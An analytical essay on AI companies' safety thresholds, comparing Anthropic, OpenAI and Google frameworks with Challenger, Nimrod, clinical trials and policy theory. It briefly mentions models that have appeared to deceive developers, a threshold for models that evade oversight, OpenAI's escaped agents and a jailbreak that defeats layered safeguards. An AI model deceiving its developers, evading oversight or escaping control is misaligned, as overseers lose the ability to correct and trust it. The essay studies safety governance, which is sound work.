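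| How failures are related | Chain of ten steps, each 95% sure: all hold | Three layers, each 90% reliable: at least one works |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 60% | 99.9% |
| All fail together | 95% | 90% |
| Never fail together | 50% | 100% |

Shared weaknesses make a chain stronger than multiplying the probabilities suggests, because the failures happen on the same occasions, but they make layers much weaker. If one jailbreak defeats the refusals, the filter and the monitor together, the chance that an attack gets through rises from 0.1% to 10%. A nuclear plant with two backup generators has the same problem when a flood can disable both. An AI company that relies on several safeguards therefore needs evidence that they fail for different reasons, which testing each one separately cannot provide.

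The table assumes the percentage for each step is right. A team that is too confident about one step is likely to be too confident about the others, for the reasons Leveson gives. If the true probability for each of the ten independent steps were 90%, the chance that all of them held would be 35%.

The level of confidence a company needs depends on what would happen if the argument were wrong. Take a release whose harm would be 1,000 times as large as its benefit, so that the break-even risk is 0.1%. If a reviewer is 95% sure of the safety case, and thinks there is a 10% chance of the harm if the case is wrong, the risk from that source alone is

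0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%,

which is five times too high. Confidence of 99% would bring it down to the break-even point, if a sound argument meant no risk at all. Changing the 10% to 1% would make the original 95% sufficient. Nobody has a reliable way to choose between those two figures for an engineered pandemic or a model that escapes control.

British practice avoids some of this arithmetic by asking whether an operator has done everything reasonably practicable. That test encourages operators to improve, but it cannot be the only condition for releasing a dangerous AI model, because a company might do everything practicable and still leave a very large risk. The defence rules address this problem by also requiring the risk to be tolerable. Somebody then has to decide what is tolerable, and the Nimrod project team had called the fire hazard that destroyed XV230 tolerable.

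## Why the thresholds failed or were changed, and how they can be written better

The Nimrod's project team could call a fire hazard tolerable because nobody outside the team checked that judgement against the aircraft. In the other cases, different parts of the threshold failed.

| Case | Measure | Level | Test | Response | Decider | What failed or held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's capability thresholds | Help with biological weapons; automation of AI research | "Significantly assist"; later, double the pace of AI progress | Quizzes, trials with people, staff surveys | ASL-3 safeguards | Company leaders | Test could not settle the question; response held |
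| Anthropic's commitment to pause | Capabilities beyond ASL-3 | Partly defined | Largely unwritten | Stop until safeguards were ready, with ASL-4 unwritten | Company leaders | Response failed; Anthropic withdrew the promise |
| OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold | Attacks on unknown software flaws | "Many" well-protected systems | Working attacks on isolated machines | Halt until a Critical standard existed | Chief executive or a designee | Measure and test held; response was blank |
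| Industry-wide limits in law | Training compute | 10^25 or 10^26 operations | A count | Extra duties, no halt | Legislators and regulators | Measure drifted |
| Nuclear safety goals | Added risk of death near a reactor | 0.1% of existing risk | Calculation from possible faults | Guide the rules, not the licence | Independent regulator | Held as a guide; test too uncertain for a pass mark |
| Trial stopping rules | Difference between groups of patients | A boundary for each look | Interim analysis | Advice to stop | Sponsor, on an independent committee's advice | Held for the hormone trial; a forecast failed for aducanumab |
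| Challenger | Temperature of the booster joints | None | Flight records, read selectively | None written | Managers at Thiokol and NASA | Level was missing; burden of proof reversed |
| Nimrod safety case | Fire and other hazards | "Tolerable" | Checking the argument against the aircraft | Sign or refuse | The ministry's project team | Test failed because nobody did it properly |

Clinical trials come closest to having all five parts of a threshold written down before anyone knows the result. A stopping rule still ended two trials because of a bad forecast, so even a complete threshold can be wrong. But when a part was missing, the people who filled it in did so late, and usually under pressure to go ahead.

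### Six causes

For some dangers, there is no record of harm to calibrate thresholds against. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* calls its estimates of harm from biological and similar weapons "highly uncertain given the lack of historical and empirical data". Google used the estimates to rank scenarios, and they can support little more than that. The same problem affects models that might escape human control. But a lack of data is a poor excuse where records exist or can be collected. NASA had flight records that linked cold weather to damaged seals, and trial sponsors can count their own patients.

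A measure can also become a worse guide to the harm it stands for. This has happened to training compute, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less of it. It also happened when NASA judged damage to the shuttle's seals against damage it had already accepted on earlier flights, and when the FDA judged aducanumab by the amount of plaque in patients' brains instead of by their decline. The problem doesn't arise when the measure is the harm itself, such as deaths in a trial.

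Tests are often too coarse or too slow for the decision they are meant to inform. The best laboratory trial on biological weapons took longer than the time between model releases, and too few participants succeeded for the results to settle much. OpenAI had less trouble with Astra, because a working attack on a previously unknown flaw needs little interpretation.

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to stop until safeguards were ready, but neither defined "ready". Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a similar gap. Google may choose specific safeguards only when a model reaches a threshold, because it can't always anticipate what will suit models beyond the current frontier. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria and found that most promised to develop safeguards without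 specifying them. Leaving a safeguard unspecified does less damage when it is cheap and familiar. Anthropic had written down its requirements for ASL-3, and it met them.

Some decision-makers also stood to lose financially from a no-go. Thiokol's managers feared losing a contract, and OpenAI's chief executive had a product to sell. But incentives don't explain every case. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra at its own expense, and the FDA changed its measure after seeing the results for aducanumab, even though it earned nothing from the drug.

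Rivals not bound by the rule matter only where companies are racing, so they played no part in the hormone trial or the Nimrod case. Several AI companies even measure risk against their competitors. When Google assesses a release, for example, it may consider whether other public models have the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards. Stelling and colleagues warn that this practice could weaken standards across companies together.

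More research should help with missing records and coarse tests. It will help much less with blank responses and deciders who have a stake in the outcome, problems that other industries have learned to handle. The scores in Stelling and colleagues fit this division. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing risk. The median company scored 20% on governance and 17% on analysing risk. These scores measure what companies wrote down, so a careful company with a thin document would score badly. Still, they suggest that companies could improve governance soonest.

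### Corrections and escapes

An organisation may change a threshold because the rule was flawed, or to avoid complying with a sound rule. Three questions help to distinguish these cases.

| Change | Was a decision waiting on it? | Was the reason new? | What did the new version still prevent? | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear regulators gave up defining a "large release" (1993) | No | Yes, staff found that it clashed with the health goals | The health goals stayed | Correction |
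| NASA waived its launch constraint six times (1985–86) | Yes, each launch | No | Almost nothing | Escape |
| The FDA accepted plaque as the measure for aducanumab (2021) | Yes | No, it already had the plaque results | Little, since the drug cleared plaque in both trials | Escape |
| Anthropic narrowed its rule on insiders (2025) | Yes, Claude Opus 4 | No | Theft by sophisticated outsiders | Mostly escape |
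| Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause (2026) | Not immediately | Partly | Delay only under certain competitive conditions | Mixed |

Changing a threshold while a decision is pending is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove bad faith. People learn most about a rule when they first have to apply it, and some rules turn out to be silly. The organisation can remove much of the doubt by applying the change only to later systems. If Anthropic had kept the old insider rule for Opus 4 and adopted the new one for its next model, few people would have suspected its motives. That choice would have been informative about its motives because it might have required delaying Opus 4.

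An organisation that is learning should sometimes find that its rules were too loose, so a policy that only loosens as models improve deserves more suspicion. Google tightened its policy in April 2026 by adding a set of lower thresholds for harms that are significant but not severe, which it announced in an update to an older post (Google DeepMind, 2025).

Outsiders can ask these questions only if they can see what changed and why. Stelling and colleagues found commitments that had weakened over time without a clear justification. Anthropic does better than most because it publishes a changelog with reasons. The changelog also allowed critics to find the insider footnote.

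### When detailed rules are worth writing

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow's theory of rules and standards predicts much of the vagueness in AI thresholds. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), he distinguished them by when the law gets its content. A rule, such as a speed limit, has its content before people act, while a standard, such as "drive safely", gets its content afterwards, when a court decides whether someone complied. Either can be simple or complicated.

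A rule usually costs more to write, because somebody has to work out the right answer in advance. A standard costs more to use, because people have to guess what it requires and a judge has to decide each case afresh. If a rule costs C more to write and saves s each time someone applies it, then over n cases it pays when

n × s > C.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a detailed rule takes 2,000 more hours to write than a standard but saves 50 hours per case. It takes 40 cases to recover the extra hours. For something that happens three times and differs each time, the standard takes much less time overall.

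Clinical trials are numerous and similar enough to justify exact boundaries, and statisticians can reuse the same mathematics in all of them. An AI company may consider releasing only a few models that come near a catastrophic threshold, each with new abilities. Kaplow's theory therefore predicts imprecise phrases like OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" and Anthropic's "strong argument", even if the companies were not being evasive.

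The theory fits less well in two respects. First, courts decide what a legal standard means, while an AI company usually decides what its own standard means. Second, more matters than the number of cases. A rule that prevents one enormous mistake may be worth drafting however long it takes, and a standard is useless if nobody has time to work out what it means before the release.

A standard is also easier to influence. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, modelled a regulator that watches what companies do before it decides what to require. Waiting helps the regulator, because companies' behaviour reveals what compliance costs them. But a company that is large relative to its market will act strategically to shape the eventual requirement, which it can't do when the rule is fixed beforehand. This is a serious concern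 for frontier AI, which has a few very large developers. If the leading companies all do modest monitoring, a regulator may come to accept that as "adequate".

Even a rare decision includes steps that recur. OpenAI may never release another model quite like Astra, but its staff often respond to alerts from their monitors. Its 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm worked as a rule that outsiders could check. By Kaplow's reasoning, a company should write detailed rules for these recurring steps and keep the standard for the final judgement.

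### Promises that are best to make and hard to keep

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained how promises can be broken even when nobody is dishonest, short-sighted or ignorant. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), they studied governments that choose the best policy at each moment, given their current situation. They called such a policy consistent and showed that it can lead to a worse result than a fixed rule. The background paper for their Nobel Prize (2004) describes this time-consistency problem as fundamental to many policy decisions.

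Their example is a flood plain where society would prefer nobody built houses. Suppose, using invented numbers, that living there is worth 20 to the residents, levees cost taxpayers 50, and floods would do 80 worth of damage without levees.

| Outcome | Total for society |
|---|---|
| Nobody builds houses | 0 |
| Houses and levees | 20 − 50 = −30 |
| Houses without levees | 20 − 80 = −60 |

The government's best plan is to promise that it will never build levees. If people believe the promise, they stay off the floodplain and the total is 0. But if they build there anyway, the government does better by breaking its promise, because the total is −30 with levees and −60 without them. People can work this out, so they build on the floodplain and the government builds the levees. It ends up at −30 even though it made the best available choice at every step.

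The later choice goes wrong because it ignores how the promise affected people's earlier decisions, which have already been made by the time the government chooses. Kydland and Prescott show that choosing again is harmless only if later policy doesn't affect earlier decisions, or if those decisions don't affect the outcome. For example, everyone would gain from free access to an invention once it exists, but a government that refused patent protection would get fewer inventions.

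Anthropic's promise to pause had this structure. In 2023 the promise could prompt earlier work on safeguards, attract staff who cared about safety and encourage other companies to follow. By 2026 Anthropic had most of those benefits, and keeping the promise would bring mainly disadvantages. Customers and investors who plan around uninterrupted releases make the promise harder to keep, much like the people who build on the flood plain.

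The theory explains only part of what happened. Anthropic also said it had learned that its tests were ambiguous and that governments would not act, whereas Kydland and Prescott's argument does not depend on new information. The government in their argument also shares society's goals, while a company has its own interests. If Anthropic would not have made the promise in 2023 had it known what it knew in 2026, the withdrawal was at least partly a correction. If it would still have made the promise for its early effects and then dropped it later, the withdrawal was a case of time inconsistency.

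Better tests help when people don't know what a policy will do, but Kydland and Prescott's problem arises even when everybody knows exactly. To solve it, somebody has to make the promise hard to break, as a law against building on the flood plain would.

Such a rule can be flexible. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule can prescribe different responses to different circumstances, provided it does so in advance. A company worried about careless rivals could specify what evidence about a competitor would relax which safeguard, and by how much. OpenAI's and Anthropic's exceptions tied to competitors did some of this, but didn't specify how far safeguards would be relaxed.

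### Early-warning levels

An early-warning level is set below the real threshold to give a company time to prepare. Google DeepMind (2024) planned to test its models often enough to get a warning before one reached a "Critical Capability Level", its term for a capability threshold. In the next version of its plan, the company defined an alert threshold as a test result indicating that a model may reach the critical level before the next round of tests.

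Take a test on which the danger begins at 60 points. Models improve by 4 points a month and the company needs three months to put safeguards in place, so it has to start by the time a model's true score is 60 − 12 = 48. But the test is imprecise, with a measurement error of 5 points (one standard deviation), and a model whose true score is 48 may score lower. To catch about 95% of such models, the alert has to be another 1.645 × 5 ≈ 8 points down:

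60 − (4 × 3) − 8 = 40.

If growth doubles to 8 points a month, the alert should be set at 60 − 24 − 8 = 28. A company that left it at 40 could have too little time to respond. A model with a true score of 40 would reach the threshold in two and a half months, and one with a true score of 48 when the alert went off would reach it in six weeks.

These figures assume continuous testing. If the company tests only every two months, a model can pass the last safe point just after one test and go unnoticed until the next, so the company must also subtract the growth over those two months.

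| Growth per month | Time to respond | Time between tests | Alert level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 3 months | Continuous | 40 |
| 8 points | 3 months | Continuous | 28 |
| 4 points | 3 months | 2 months | 32 |
| 4 points | 6 months | Continuous | 28 |

If safeguards take a long time to prepare, the alert has to trigger at a lower capability level, just as it does when AI progress is fast. A company that prepares safeguards early can therefore set the alert at a higher level and have fewer false alarms.

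In spring 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) quotes the company's forecast that a revision "in the next few months" could reach the critical level. It also quotes Google's statement that it had sped up its work on safeguards, which is the response an alert is meant to prompt. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, a comparison published that November, still recorded a Google model above the alert threshold and below the critical level. So did the model card for the later Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure* excerpts.

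Models had not reached the critical level as soon as Google thought possible. The alert may have left a generous margin, which is better than too little. But an alert that is triggered by one model after another provides little information, and Google has to rely on expert judgement about how far each model is from the critical level. Google allows itself to update the alert threshold if a model's capabilities are still far from the critical level and the risk remains acceptable.

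Updating a threshold can be reasonable, but it can also use up the margin. In the example, a company that raised the alert from 40 to 50 because nothing had gone wrong would leave itself only half a month of growth after allowing for measurement error. To justify the change, it would need evidence that its tests had become more precise, its safeguards quicker to build or progress slower, and the absence of harm so far is not evidence of any of these, as NASA found.

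The main objection to early warnings is that capabilities can jump. A model that scored 39 would set off no alert, and a successor 25 points better would pass both the alert level and the threshold at once. Early warnings also need a scale on which a score of 60 has a clear meaning, and biology has no such scale. For AI research, Google's lower critical level applies when a model "has been used" to accelerate progress substantially beyond historical rates. A company can confirm that only after it has happened, so the alert would have to depend on another measure that changes earlier.

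Early warnings are still among the better-supported ways to improve thresholds. Anthropic had its classifiers ready for Opus 4 because it had taken the previous model's modest improvement seriously. The Carnegie Endowment primer recommended such a buffer in 2024.

### A stated default for unclear evidence

When tests are inconclusive, the decision depends on the default. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Opus 4 is the clearest recent example, since the company could not rule out dangerous uplift and so applied the stricter safeguards. On the eve of the Challenger launch, participants had a sound default but stopped applying it during a telephone call. A default therefore has to be written in words that a tired manager can apply, such as "if the engineers responsible for the part do not recommend launch, there is no launch".

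One of Google's lower thresholds concerns a model's ability to understand its situation and evade oversight. A model reaches it when Google "cannot rule out" that the model could significantly undermine human control without further safeguards. An inconclusive result is therefore enough to trigger the threshold, which avoids arguments about how to treat one.

The objection to caution is the burden it puts on companies, which was moderate for ASL-3 but could stop a company altogether at higher levels. Companies can make caution less burdensome by allowing an option between release and no release. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported in September 2026 that Google was withholding Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for the time being. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers a trusted-access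 scheme, the Fairwind Program, and external testing. Limiting access by default would let a company learn more before deciding on a general release, but it would not address a model that is dangerous inside the company, as OpenAI's escaped agents were.

### Tests and safeguards fixed before training

A company could refuse to start training a model until it has written down the tests, the pass marks and the required safeguards. Trial sponsors routinely set their criteria before a trial begins, and this worked in the hormone trial. OpenAI, by contrast, published its requirements for Astra on the day it found them satisfied.

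The objection to specifying tests in advance is that they become outdated, which is why Anthropic stopped doing it. A list that couldn't be changed would also have prevented OpenAI from using the behavioural test it based on the Hugging Face incident.

Statisticians dealt with a similar difficulty by fixing a formula and leaving the dates open. An AI company could similarly fix what a replacement test must show. It might let staff add a harder test at any time, but drop an old one only if the new test would have caught every model the old one caught. Safeguards could work the same way, with a provisional standard that staff may tighten at any time but loosen only for the next model. The company would sometimes have to work with a clumsy requirement for a few months, which is a real drawback, though probably a smaller one than having no requirement when the model is ready.

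### Outside deciders

Newman and colleagues argue that people outside the companies should help set thresholds as well as check compliance. They point to food and medicines, where the manufacturer is not the sole judge of safety. They find it "chilling" that Google alone decided where to set its threshold, whether Gemini had crossed it and what to do. Google's 2026 framework leaves approval to an "appropriate governance function" within the company and does not specify which.

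The hormone trial and the offshore safety cases support this remedy well, because in both an outside body had real influence over whether work continued.

But a decider can be independent in name only or fail to use its independence, as QinetiQ did with the Nimrod. Newman and colleagues doubt that industry bodies count as independent when the leading developers provide nearly all their money. The strongest objection is that even a truly outside decider has more freedom to be wrong when there is no written threshold. The FDA overrode its advisers on aducanumab, and the US government took Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026 without published criteria. Outside deciders therefore work best when the level and the test are already in writing, and worst on the questions that AI companies have found hardest to specify.

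In California, companies instead write the rules and the state punishes breaches. Stelling and colleagues note that the fine is at most $1 million per violation and that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. For a leading developer, that amount is trivial compared with the revenue from a major model. Companies also have an incentive to be vague, because a promise to do what is "appropriate" is hard to break. A legislature could reduce that incentive by requiring each framework to specify all five parts.

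### Renewal on a fixed date

A compute limit can be far out of date within two years, so a threshold should have an expiry date. Google reviews its framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is inadequate. Outsiders also have less reason to suspect a company's motives if it revises its policy every March, whether or not a model is awaiting release, than if it does so days before a launch.

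What happens when a threshold expires matters more than the expiry date. If nothing replaces it, a company that dislikes the threshold can just wait for it to expire, whereas a stricter replacement gives the company a reason to update it before then. The replacement might, for instance, treat every model above the last tested capability level as having crossed the threshold.

The objection to regular renewal is that each renewal is an opportunity to weaken the rules, and Kydland and Prescott's argument applies every time. Delaying looser terms by twelve months would help, because the people voting for a change usually could not know which model would benefit. Stricter terms could apply at once. A company that had mistakenly made a term too strict would have to keep it for a year, so the rule would need an exception for emergencies, though Anthropic's experience suggests that exceptions grow.

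### What one would have promised years earlier

Another way to notice drift is to ask what a reasonable person would have committed to several years ago, before anyone was used to current systems. In 2020, that person might well have promised to stop work if an AI system deceived its developers or pretended to share their aims. Models have since done things that at least resemble this, and work has continued. Either the 2020 threshold would have been too low, or people have since become used to something that should worry them.

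Imagining a promise that someone could have made in 2020 is a useful exercise but poor evidence, because nobody made that promise and whoever invents it now can choose one that suits their case. Early fears can also be mistaken. Anthropic, for example, came to think that its first rule on models that copy themselves was mistaken.

Documents that companies actually published are better, because nobody can adjust them to fit. OpenAI's first framework, which the Carnegie Endowment quotes, allowed the company to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. OpenAI later dropped that wording and asked instead whether safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. Under the original wording, it would have had to argue that its safeguards lowered Astra's risk by two levels, from Critical to Medium. The comparison is rough because OpenAI had redefined its levels by then. It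 might have made the argument successfully, but readers would have known what it had to show.

Old promises can be vague too. Google's first framework, which the primer also quotes, committed the company to putting further deployment or development on hold "or implement[ing] additional protocols" if a model reached the evaluation thresholds before safeguards were ready. The second option allows almost any response. The question will be worth asking in 2030 only if companies record now which results would make them stop, in terms specific enough to show whether their successors kept to them.
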